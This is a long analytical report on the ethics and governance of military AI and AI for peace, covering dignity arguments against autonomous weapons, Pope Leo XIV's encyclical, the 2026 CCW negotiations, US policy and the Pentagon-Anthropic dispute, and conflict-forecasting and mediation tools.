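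Suppose an army is about to fight in a town, where human soldiers would kill about 20 civilians and an autonomous weapon about 10. The residents might well prefer the weapon. Such a case is imaginable, given Arkin's claim that machines could obey the law better than soldiers.

Sparrow calls the appeal to the residents' consent a red herring. The attackers have in effect told the residents to accept one danger or face a worse one, and agreement under those conditions does not give anyone permission. He is right that the residents' consent cannot justify the attack. But if the attack is lawful and will happen anyway, overruling the residents in the name of their own dignity is hard to justify, because ten people who also have dignity would die as a result.

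Sparrow also argues that doing better than average is the wrong standard. A soldier who carelessly kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by saying that others kill three. We expect soldiers not to kill civilians carelessly at all, and he thinks no one should send a machine that will predictably break the rules. But a general who sends thousands of soldiers can also predict that some will break them. Perfection is a sensible standard for judging each soldier, but it doesn't help the general choose whom to send.

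In practice, these are rarely the only two options. If the weapon would kill fewer civilians because it has better sensors, the army could give those sensors to soldiers and leave the decision with them. If that reduced the deaths to 11, full autonomy would save one more life rather than ten. That life still matters, but the case for autonomy would be much weaker. Anyone who claims that an autonomous weapon saves lives should compare it with the best alternative that keeps a person in charge.

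### Which arguments apply to decision support

The Strategy Bridge notes that people who act on a decision-support system's output still make the decision to kill, which to that extent preserves respect for those affected. Whether this holds for a particular system depends on what the person reviewing its output does.

| Argument | Autonomous weapon | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| **People reduced to data** | Applies when the weapon selects people by sensor | Applies fully if a score settles who dies |
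| **Nobody recognises the victim** | Gets stronger as the area and time grow | Applies only if the reviewer does not consider the person |
| **No mercy** | Applies where a soldier could have held fire | Weaker, because an officer can refuse but seldom sees the person |
| **Users lose moral restraint** | They may not see the results | They may approve hundreds of targets a week |

A system like Lavender can therefore be worse for dignity than a Harpy, although only the Harpy is autonomous. If officers really spent 20 seconds on each name and mostly checked that it belonged to a man, they did not consider whether that particular man should die. An officer who looked into his case and had doubts about the score would answer the objection about recognition, but she could still be wrong to rely on his phone calls.

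### Magnifica Humanitas

Pope Leo XIV released his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on 25 May 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026) says he addressed it to everyone, not only to Catholics. At its presentation he said that AI needed to be "disarmed", comparing this with the Church's work for nuclear disarmament. He meant that AI should be freed from uses that make it an instrument of domination, exclusion and death, not abandoned, and he mentions medicine as a field where it can do good.

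Paragraphs 197 to 200 deal with AI in war. Leo first demands the strictest ethical limits on its development and use, to protect human dignity and the sanctity of life and to prevent an arms race. His central argument, in paragraph 198, is that moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognizing the other as a person. Because it cannot be reduced to calculation, people may not entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), a summary by the American bishops' conference, quotes this paragraph at length. Leo allows that developers can instil values in AI systems, but a system with good values would still have no conscience and bear no responsibility.

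Leo also argues from consequences. He expects AI to make conflict faster and more impersonal, to turn defence into the prediction of threats, and so to reduce victims to data. Any technology that lets people attack without seeing a human face, he thinks, makes violence easier to choose. In paragraph 200 he sets out three requirements:

- A human being must be accountable, through a clear chain of responsibility.
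- Lethal force must remain under the control of aware and responsible people, who may not delegate it to automated processes.
- Countries must build a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians and infrastructure.

The argument about conscience combines two of the four arguments above, on recognition and on what delegation does to people. Leo's complaint about unseen faces also applies to artillery and piloted drones, so he avoids the charge of inconsistency over artillery, but his complaint is then much broader than an objection to AI. The word "irreversible" also covers more than weapons, such as software that refuses asylum to someone who is then killed in their home country. But it needs some limit, since a ship's defences also act irreversibly when they destroy a missile, which has nobody on board.

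A reader can accept the three requirements without believing that God made us in his image. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) welcomed them as a continuation of the Church's earlier appeals. The Council on Foreign Relations was also favourable, but pointed to Ukraine, which uses AI and autonomous weapons to defend itself against Russia. Ukraine is a difficult case for Leo's argument about consequences, because a weapon that makes attacking cheaper can also make defence possible for a country with fewer soldiers.

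Much of the criticism concerned another passage, paragraph 192, in which Leo upholds the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense" but calls just war theory outdated because people have too often used it to justify any kind of war. In this tradition, a war is justified only if it has a just cause, is a last resort and does proportionate harm. Stimson (2026) replies in *Pope Leo, AI, and Just War Theory* that the theory restrains war. Providence's *Contra Pope Leo in Magnifica Humanitas, Just War Theory Is Not Outdated* (2026) complains that about a fifth of the encyclical deals with war and peace without engaging with the tradition's moral foundations.

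Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* agrees with the demand for rigorous limits on military AI but asks what would replace just war theory. The criticism matters for AI because requiring a human to decide on the use of force does not settle when force is justified. That person would still need standards such as "proportionate" and "last resort". Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* replies that the encyclical itself uses just war criteria to assess AI weapons. If so, Leo still applies the theory's tests, though he rejects its name. Even The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet that defends the theory, finds him most persuasive on autonomous weapons.

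### The Martens clause and public opinion

Some lawyers think public revulsion could itself affect whether a weapon is legal. They rely on the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Its modern version in Additional Protocol I provides that where no treaty applies, civilians and combatants remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

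Lawyers read the Martens Clause in at least three ways. On the narrowest reading, it only reminds states that customary law still binds them where no treaty applies. Some lawyers also use it to interpret unclear rules. On the broadest reading, a weapon can be unlawful simply because it offends humanity or the public conscience. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but did not declare nuclear weapons unlawful in all circumstances. Basing a ban on autonomous weapons on the clause alone would therefore be risky.

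In late 2020, Ipsos surveyed people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and found that 62% opposed autonomous weapons and 21% favoured them. Two-thirds of the opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill. But in a 2016 study of Americans, Michael Horowitz found that opposition weakened when he described the weapons as protecting US troops.

In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, support for military AI was lower for more automated uses and for lethal uses. People who favoured the use of military force were more supportive in general. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country must not fall behind.

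These results support a special rule for fully autonomous weapons more than they support a general objection to military AI. But the researchers surveyed people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries, not people in Gaza, Iran or Ukraine, who have more experience of what these systems do. Conscience is also more than a first reaction to a questionnaire. Otherwise, a government could make a weapon acceptable by advertising it well. A better test would be to give people the strongest arguments on both sides and time to discuss them, and then ask whether they still object.

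### When forecasts call a community dangerous

Conflict forecasts can affect how officials treat everyone in a district, even though they do not kill anyone. When Leo XIV (2026) presented his encyclical, he spoke of algorithms that block access to healthcare, jobs and security because of prejudiced data, and of people who have no voice in such decisions. A forecast can do similar damage if it warns that people are in danger and officials come to see those people as a threat.

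Even a perfect forecast of fighting in a place contains almost no information about any one person who lives there. Suppose a model correctly warns of fighting in a district of 200,000 people, and 200 of them (0.1%) take up arms. An official who treated every resident as a likely fighter would be wrong about the other 199,800.

Scoring places does not in itself violate human dignity. A map of malaria risk is acceptable, as is a forecast that helps an agency store food near people who may need it. Scoring becomes a problem when officials use the score to impose a burden, for example by refusing visas to everyone from a district or searching their homes, because they would be making people suffer for what their neighbours might do. The German judges allowed force against hijackers because the hijackers had chosen to attack, and people do not make that choice by living in a particular district.

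When an army warns civilians to leave an area, some stay because they are old, ill or have nowhere to go. They are still civilians under humanitarian law, so it would be a mistake for software to treat anyone who remains as a probable fighter. The court rejected a similar inference when it refused to treat boarding a plane as consent to be shot down.

*AI Risks for Sustainable Peace*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, describes dignity as partly a matter of relationships, which people sustain by recognising and including one another. It warns against software that monitors or profiles groups without considering context or giving people a way to challenge the result. Its examples include Israel's use of facial recognition at checkpoints in the occupied Palestinian territories and China's use of it to monitor Uyghurs in Xinjiang. ICIP also argues that officials must be able to make exceptions,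 because a person's situation may not fit the software's categories.

Waldron's account leads to a similar requirement. If a government wants to restrict someone because of a risk score, it owes that person a reason and a chance to answer. A government can't hold 200,000 hearings over a forecast about a whole district, but local people could still comment on the data. They might know that a "clash" recorded last month was a wedding party firing into the air, or that the two groups the model predicts will fight have just made peace.

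Refusing to make forecasts does not always respect people more than making them. When a model rates a remote district as peaceful because nobody reported the killings there, aid agencies that follow it will send supplies elsewhere. If every person has equal worth, forecasters need to look for unrecorded deaths and tell users where such a search was not possible.

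## What governments have agreed about human control of force

Governments have agreed more readily that people remain responsible for weapons than that human dignity limits what people may delegate to weapons. In 2019, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, adopted 11 guiding principles. Under one of them, humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The introduction to the list mentions "relevant ethical perspectives", but none of the principles mentions dignity.

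States could easily accept the principle about accountability because it rules out very little. Suppose a general sends a thousand drones to search a province for a month and attack anything that looks like an armed vehicle. He has not transferred accountability to the drones, since no court could try them, and he may be willing to accept it himself. But he can't have known much about what they would hit. To prevent such attacks, states would have to agree on limits to the area, the time and the targets, and on records that let someone check afterwards. Most of the later argument has been about such details.

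### The draft rules

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings of experts, which took place in each of the next three years. A formal group of governmental experts followed. Its last mandate, which the UN (2025) reproduces, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group therefore had to write the contents of an agreement before anyone decided whether it would be a treaty.

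By December 2025 the experts had a fairly detailed draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It defined an autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A state would need "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to use one lawfully. States were to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They were also to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission through learning in the field, and to make sure it could be switched off or would disable itself. Operators were to have training and an interface they could understand, and states were to take measures against automation bias.

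These measures would have partly met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires that someone understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. The general with the thousand drones would have found the measures hard to follow.

The definition remained in dispute until the last day. According to a UN transcript, the chair explained that a weapon counts as autonomous if it is capable of the three tasks, whatever its makers designed it for. The definition seems to exclude a weapon that officers send against a particular group of targets they have picked out themselves, such as a tank formation, but it includes one they send to look for tanks in general, because that weapon determines which tanks to attack. On that reading, the Harpy counts as autonomous because it searches for any radar that fits its target description.

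Maven and Lavender fall outside this definition because people carry out the attacks. A treaty based on it would therefore not cover the targeting software that US forces were using when they hit the school in Minab.

### What the experts kept and removed

The chair dates the final report Friday 4 September 2026, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The dates probably differ because the chair proposed on Friday evening to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that keeps a meeting officially on its last scheduled day. The chair asked delegates to return at 7.30 p.m. to finish.

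A week later, governments discussed the result at a preparatory meeting. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of that meeting and not an official record, but the delegates broadly agree about what the report gained and lost. The table compares their accounts and Human Rights Watch's with the earlier drafts.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Report of September 2026 |
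|---|---|---|
| **Responsibility** | No one can transfer it to machines | Kept |
| **Human role** | Human judgement and control | Kept, with fewer practical measures |
| **Ethics** | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| **Unpredictable weapons** | No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Removed |
| **Traceability and explainability** | Required, along with predictability and reliability | Removed |
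| **Modified weapons** | Legal review after significant changes | Left for later talks |
| **Manufacture and transfer** | States to refrain if a weapon cannot comply with IHL | Removed |

The reference to ethical considerations was short and vague, but it was one of the few passages in the draft that could have supported an objection based on dignity. A government that thinks it is wrong for a machine to select a person, however accurately, will now have to raise that objection in the next round of talks without support from the agreed text.

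Even supporters of a ban on weapons that target people often argue for it on grounds other than dignity. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed such a ban because a weapon might attack soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, police forces might start using it, and it might reach criminals and armed groups. The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops, which may be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time a weapon strikes it. These are good arguments, but much better sensors would weaken the ones about surrender and the bus without weakening the dignity objection. The ban on targeting people is missing from the report, and the ICRC listed it in September as unfinished business.

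The December draft does not use the words reliability, predictability or traceability, although Brazil told the preparatory meeting that all earlier drafts had referred to them. The July 2026 draft did include them, together with explainability. In the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair presented a revised text in the final week and noted that some delegations did not regard these as agreed terms in humanitarian law. He tried adding definitions, but the terms were still dropped.

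The complaint is partly justified for explainability, since neural networks are opaque even to engineers. Traceability is a more modest requirement, because an army could record what a weapon's sensors detected, which target description the data matched and who set that description, even if nobody could explain the network itself. Without such a record, states that agree somebody is responsible for a death may still be unable to identify that person.

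The chair cut the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because of a dispute over wording. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and the chair feared that the milder "should" would make duties that already bind states look optional. He left the subject to future negotiations.

Human Rights Watch blames certain states, "including Russia and the United States", for insisting on weaker wording, and Austria complained of fundamental changes that a few delegations had proposed at the last minute. The American delegate, describing the same week, praised the agreement on the definition and on the human role, and said the group had simply needed more time to settle how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. Both accounts could be accurate, since under a consensus rule a government can remove a sentence by not agreeing to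 it before the deadline.

States also disagree about what they have accepted. Many delegates now refer to "control and human judgment" rather than "human judgement and control". The change may be deliberate, because the new wording no longer clearly requires the control itself to be human. Italy's delegate said that the human role could be exercised "directly or indirectly". Türkiye put on record its understanding that the phrase sets no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Under these readings, the general could argue that he controlled his drones by programming them.

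The deletions leave existing law unchanged. Panama pointed out that nobody can read the report as weakening rules such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Brazil, Cuba and the ICRC criticised the report but still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### Why the Review Conference did not start treaty negotiations

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on autonomous weapons. Early on 21 November, the parties instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains that some delegations had rejected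 the word "negotiate".

Anews reports that the expert group will develop an instrument over two years and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a treaty was still possible. She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The new mandate goes further than the previous one because the group must now produce an instrument rather than list what one might contain, but the governments that objected to negotiating this year can object again in 2028.

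In September, Russia's delegate had argued that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and he saw no convincing case for further restrictions. He accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. He also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. This is close to Ronald Arkin's argument, but Arkin wanted proof before armies used such weapons, and Russia offered none. If every state defines human control for itself, other states can learn very little from its promise to maintain that control.

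In September, the United States delegate asked for more time, with a mandate of several years, more meetings, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how armies apply the law. He did not reject a treaty in that speech. But LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports, citing the *Guardian*, that the United States did not support binding rules in November. The article also describes Russia as drawing out the talks to prevent stricter limits.

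Supporters of a treaty replied that the open questions were a reason to negotiate. Norway argued that states could settle them during the negotiations. Austria warned that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted a protocol within a year because armies were already testing and deploying the weapons. The ICRC's delegate, trying to prevent another round of discussion, told the September meeting that the experts' mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done". After the conference the ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity.

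Singapore made the best case for caution when its delegate said that a treaty would hardly be effective if the countries with the most advanced weapons refused to join. The history of landmines gives this argument mixed support. When talks on landmines stalled in the CCW, a group of states negotiated a ban outside it in 1997. Russia, China and the United States stayed out, but production and trade still fell sharply. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Autonomous weapons may be even harder to give up, since Ukraine and Russia are both coming to rely on them.

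The CCW also offers a way around Singapore's objection, because its parties choose which protocols to join. The United States and Russia could let others adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons and then decline to sign it. But they would not allow negotiations to start, which suggests that they expect a treaty to put pressure on them even if they did not join.

### How many states support a treaty

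Campaigners and journalists give very different figures for the number of states in favour, mostly because they count different things. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* describes a 2025 joint statement that the draft was ready for negotiation. Support grew quickly after a group of African states joined the call in March 2026. The highest figures come from votes in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member. Stop Killer Robots (2025) covers the earlier of the two votes in the table.

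| States | What they did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **42** | Declared the draft ready for negotiation in September 2025 | Article 36 |
| **47** | Joined Brazil's statement of September 2026, separate from one by African states | UN |
| **76** | Had backed a move to negotiations by September 2026; 70 of them are CCW parties | Human Rights Watch |
| **Over 100** | Favoured a new treaty at the time of the November conference | LB.ua |
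| **156** | Voted for the First Committee's resolution in 2025 | Stop Killer Robots |
| **163** | Supported the First Committee's resolution in 2026 | Anews, citing the ICRC |

The figure of 70 is the most useful for predicting what the CCW will do, because only the CCW's 128 parties take part in the decision. Seventy is 55% of the parties, enough to win an ordinary vote, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

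In the final version of its 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete the experts' work "with a view to future negotiations". A government could vote for that without committing itself to a treaty. It might not want one soon, or might not have decided whether it wanted one at all.

### The Holy See's position paper

The Holy See, which represents the Catholic Church in diplomacy, made the dignity argument to the conference in a position paper dated 19 November. According to the journalist Daniel Payne's *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, the paper repeated the arguments of *Magnifica Humanitas* about conscience and about reducing victims to data. It also warned that autonomous weapons separate decision-makers from the "human cost of conflicts".

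The Holy See's paper asked for a binding agreement and, until there is one, a moratorium on developing autonomous weapons. Russia disagrees, holding that existing law is enough. If it is wrong to let a machine decide that a person will die, an army could commit that wrong in an attack that obeys every rule on distinction and proportionality. A government that accepts only the legal argument has no reason to object to such an attack.

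The Holy See also set a higher standard for control than the expert group did. It wants decisions about life and death to remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". An officer who approves a name every 20 seconds formally supervises the process, but her control would be hard to call effective or self-aware. The standard therefore also covers decision support, which the CCW's definition leaves out. Such a standard would be difficult to turn into law, because an inspector can measure how long an officer looked at a file but not how aware she was of what she was doing.

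One of the paper's less familiar arguments is that making peace and rebuilding afterwards "also depend on how hostilities are conducted". People may find it harder to live beside a former enemy if they believe a machine killed their relatives without anyone having considered them. This is plausible, but there is little evidence so far. Researchers could examine it after the war in Ukraine.

The moratorium is the least likely of the Holy See's demands to succeed. The experts had just removed references to design and development from their report, so states have not even agreed on principles for those stages. A ban on development would also be hard to verify, because much of the work is software and a remotely piloted drone can look the same as an autonomous one. Ukraine would have good reason to fear that Russia would ignore a ban that Ukraine obeyed.

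### Non-binding texts on military AI

Governments have gone further on some points in non-binding agreements. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and published a revised version that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, though not Russia or China. Unlike the CCW talks, the declaration covers all military AI, including decision support. Endorsing states agree to train staff against automation bias, to test systems for well-defined uses, and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

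They also agree that their defence personnel should be able to audit how developers built a system and what data they used. This is in tension with Human Rights Watch's account that, three years later, the United States helped weaken a text that lost its reference to traceability. A possible explanation is that the declaration lets each government audit itself in private, whereas a treaty could give other states grounds to ask for the results.

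The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Support for the summit texts has shrunk as they have become more practical. At the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China supported a general call to action. About 60 countries endorsed a more specific "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document. The United States and China, whose armies have the most military AI, did not sign.

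Support in the General Assembly has held up much better:

| Resolution | Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **78/241 (2023)** | Autonomous weapons | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| **79/62 (2024)** | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| **79/239 (2024)** | Military AI in general | 159 | 2 | 5 |
| **80/57 (2025)** | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The United States voted for the General Assembly's first two resolutions on autonomous weapons and against the third. Such resolutions are recommendations, so a large majority shows most governments' position but does not bind any of them.

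### Keeping nuclear decisions human

The most powerful states have come closest to a common position on AI in nuclear weapons policy. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use them.

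The 2022 promise covers more than the agreement between Biden and Xi. Suppose early-warning software wrongly reports incoming missiles, and a president has ten minutes to respond. If he orders a launch, the agreement between Biden and Xi has been kept, because a human made the decision. The 2022 promise also covers actions that inform the decision, so people would have to remain involved in assessing the warning. In 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, partly because it showed so few of them. The agreement between Biden and Xi applies only to the final order, so it would not require a person in Petrov's role.

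States have been reluctant to put the broader promise into international texts. The United States included it in the first version of its Political Declaration but dropped it from the revised one, although the Seoul blueprint later used similar language. In November 2025, the First Committee approved a resolution on the dangers of integrating AI into nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it.

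No inspectors verify pledges to keep nuclear weapons under human control, and no country is likely to show its rivals how its nuclear command system works. The pledges are still somewhat credible, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without permission. Governments have a much weaker motive to keep people involved in targeting with conventional weapons, where speed can win battles and mistakes usually kill another country's civilians.

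### American policy and the limits set by a supplier

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some systems are exempt, such as those that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles under human supervision, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement for urgent military need.

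The directive does not require a human to approve every attack. A commander could exercise judgment by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy in which he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not quite do what people want. He also ordered officials to add terms allowing "any lawful use" to AI contracts within 180 days. Those terms brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic, which makes Claude, because Anthropic's contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

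The Pentagon argued that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate. Officials said they had no plans for either use, the law already dealt with the danger, and commanders could not stop to ask a supplier's permission in a crisis. This is partly an argument about authority, because voters can remove a government that uses weapons badly but not the head of a technology company.

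Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that today's AI models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not object to such weapons in principle. He thought they might one day be important for national defence, and he offered to help make them more reliable. Better technology could therefore resolve his objection, unlike the Holy See's.

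On 27 February, after Amodei refused to drop the two limits, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label the government normally reserves for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. The same night, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, saying it would not allow its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can change it, so this wording offers less protection than a flat refusal.

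Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and one supply-chain designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. The rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts for the time being, but other agencies could keep using Claude.

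The two limits would have done little to protect the families in Minab. Anthropic had ruled out weapons that choose their own targets, but not helping people choose targets, and Claude was reportedly used alongside Maven during the war with Iran. A supplier that wanted to protect civilians from careless targeting would have needed different terms, such as a minimum time for checking each target or a right to see how often the system was wrong. The Pentagon would probably have resisted those terms even more strongly.

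## How dignity and responsibility can be built into AI for peace

Governments and companies have argued mostly over rules for weapons. Far fewer of the rules they have debated cover AI for peace, the use of AI to prevent, end or recover from armed conflict. But an official who relies on an AI forecast to choose which district gets a mediator is also making an AI-assisted decision, and people may die if she chooses badly. Although she has many ethical principles to follow, there is little evidence to show her which tools work.

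### What AI for peace does now

One of the few estimates of lives saved comes from Syria, where the company Hala Systems ran a warning system called Sentry. Volunteers reported warplanes taking off, and sensors recognised aircraft by their sound. Software compared each flight with earlier ones to predict where and when the plane would strike, then sent warnings to phones and set off sirens. Hala estimated that Sentry reduced casualties by 20% to 30% in heavily bombed areas. The figure is uncertain because the company was assessing its own product during a war, but a few minutes' notice can give people time to reach a cellar.

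Sentry warned the people in danger directly, so nobody had to persuade a ministry to act. Most conflict forecasts go to officials, who then have to decide what to do. Hegre (2025), in *How artificial intelligence can support peace*, suggests that AI could also help with scenario analysis, which compares how a conflict might develop under different conditions. That would be closer to what officials need than a probability alone.

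Other tools, several of them listed in *Perspectives of an Alternative AI-Enhanced and Human Centred Peace Ethics Today* (Werner, 2025), look for danger in what people say and write. UN Global Pulse, the UN's data-innovation unit, works on software that detects rumours, grievances and hate speech on radio and social media. The UN's political department has two tools, Sparrow and Qatalog, for analysing large amounts of text. PeaceTech Lab, which began at the US Institute of Peace, makes similar software for local groups, and AI for Peace Africa trains African Union officials. Werner gives no results for these programmes.

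In mediation, AI mostly helps large numbers of people take part. In 2020 and 2021, the UN mission in Libya used Remesh, software from an American company, to hold online discussions with hundreds of Libyans at a time. Participants typed answers to the mediators' questions and voted on some of each other's answers. The software then predicted their votes on the rest. A mediator could learn within minutes that 70% of participants agreed with a statement, but that figure would include predicted votes. Participants strongly supported holding national elections in December 2021, but the elections did not take place.

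The Finnish peace foundation CMI held digital dialogues about Sudan in July 2023, three months after war broke out. *AI for peace* (Giovanardi, 2024) cites a favourable account of these dialogues, which also warns that they need careful planning and cannot solve a conflict by themselves. People without a phone or a safe internet connection cannot take part, and in a war they may be the people in most danger.

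There is better evidence on whether AI can help people agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) tested a language model on small groups of people in Britain. The model drafted a group statement from the members' opinions on a political question, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. But they were strangers discussing public policy, so the result may not hold for people whose relatives were killed by the other side in a war.

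Drones and satellite images can make it safer to monitor a ceasefire. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include Russia and Ukraine, used them with cameras and patrols in eastern Ukraine until 2022. Its monitors recorded about 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017. AI might have sorted the recordings faster, but better information would not have made either side stop shooting.

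ACCORD's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Conflict Prevention and Management in Africa* describes how UN peacekeepers use drones equipped with AI, and predicts that AI will improve their surveillance, logistics and decisions. But in 2014 the UN's internal auditors looked at 507 attacks on civilians and found that peacekeepers had responded immediately to only 20% of them. In many of the other cases, the mission knew about the attack or the threat. Better surveillance would help most where commanders are already willing to send troops.

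### Marwala's proposals

Marwala, the rector of the UN University, has written several articles on how to govern conflict forecasts. In one for UNU he sets four requirements:

- **Explainability**: policymakers should learn which variables matter, how they interact and where the forecast is uncertain.
- **Institutional accountability**: an institution should disclose who created the model, what data and assumptions it uses, and how well it has performed.
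- **No overreliance**: AI should support diplomatic decisions, while political responsibility stays with people.
- **Continuous monitoring**: staff should keep checking and updating the model, because conflicts change.

Institutional accountability would make the most immediate difference, because it gives users specific questions to ask. Marwala's 75% accuracy figure for early neural networks would not meet this requirement. The third requirement needs more detail, because telling officials not to rely too much on a forecast does little if they lack the time, information or authority to disagree with it. None of the four requirements obliges anyone to respond to a warning.

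United Nations University's *From Black Box to Watchtower*, also by Marwala, adds proposals for two international institutions. Governments would share information through trusted data spaces, with rules on who may see what. Independent auditors with real authority would assess high-risk AI systems. States would follow common transparency standards but would not have to reveal sensitive capabilities. Marwala does not explain who would appoint the auditors or what they could do to a government that refused to cooperate.

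He also recommends an older technique called rough sets, which makes a model's uncertainty easier to see. The software sorts past cases into groups that look the same on the available data, then checks what happened in each group. For example, it might group districts using only three facts: recent violence, drought and an approaching election.

| What the data show | Past cases | Cases followed by serious violence | Zone |
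|---|---|---|---|
| **Violence, drought and election** | 5 | 5 | Certain |
| **Violence only** | 60 | 9 | Boundary |
| **None of the three** | 700 | 0 | Certain peace |

The method treats a new case's outcome as certain if every past case in its group ended the same way, and places the new case in the boundary region if the outcomes differed. Marwala considers this region the model's most important output because it directs attention to places where the outcome is still open. He would combine rough sets with fuzzy logic, which replaces yes-or-no facts with degrees, so that a district might count as 0.7 "in drought". An official can read and challenge the resulting rules.

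The word "certain" could mislead her, though. Five past cases are weak evidence, and adding more facts makes the problem worse, because with enough facts every district becomes unique, and a group with only one past case always looks certain. The boundary region is also too broad. It would include both a group with 9 violent cases out of 60 and one with 50 out of 60, so she would still need a probability to tell them apart. Marwala prefers a hybrid in which a complex model finds the risk and a simpler one explains it.

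United Nations University's *The Algorithmic Architecture of Peace* argues that Africans should help write the rules for AI rather than merely receive the technology. This is a reasonable demand in conflict forecasting, because VIEWS makes its most detailed forecasts for Africa and the Middle East, but its teams are in Oslo and Uppsala.

### Globethics, the Rome Declaration and the UN principles

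Dietrich Werner, who wrote the survey of AI tools, is president of Globethics, an ethics foundation in Geneva. He proposes an "AI for Peace Program" that would help with early warning, ceasefire monitoring, mediation and recovery after war. His main addition to Marwala's proposals is an argument about money. Governments spent $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, and Werner wants them to move part of such spending to peace, including dedicated funds for peace technology.

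Werner also wants a strict separation between AI for peace and military AI. For the war in Ukraine, he suggests software that could verify reports of ceasefire violations, map each side's interests and test possible compromises. He insists that neither side should be able to use these tools for its own purposes. But he does not give a budget or name a body to run the programme. Globethics's (2026) report on its work in 2025 lists AI ethics and peace under separate headings, so the programme seems to be only a proposal.

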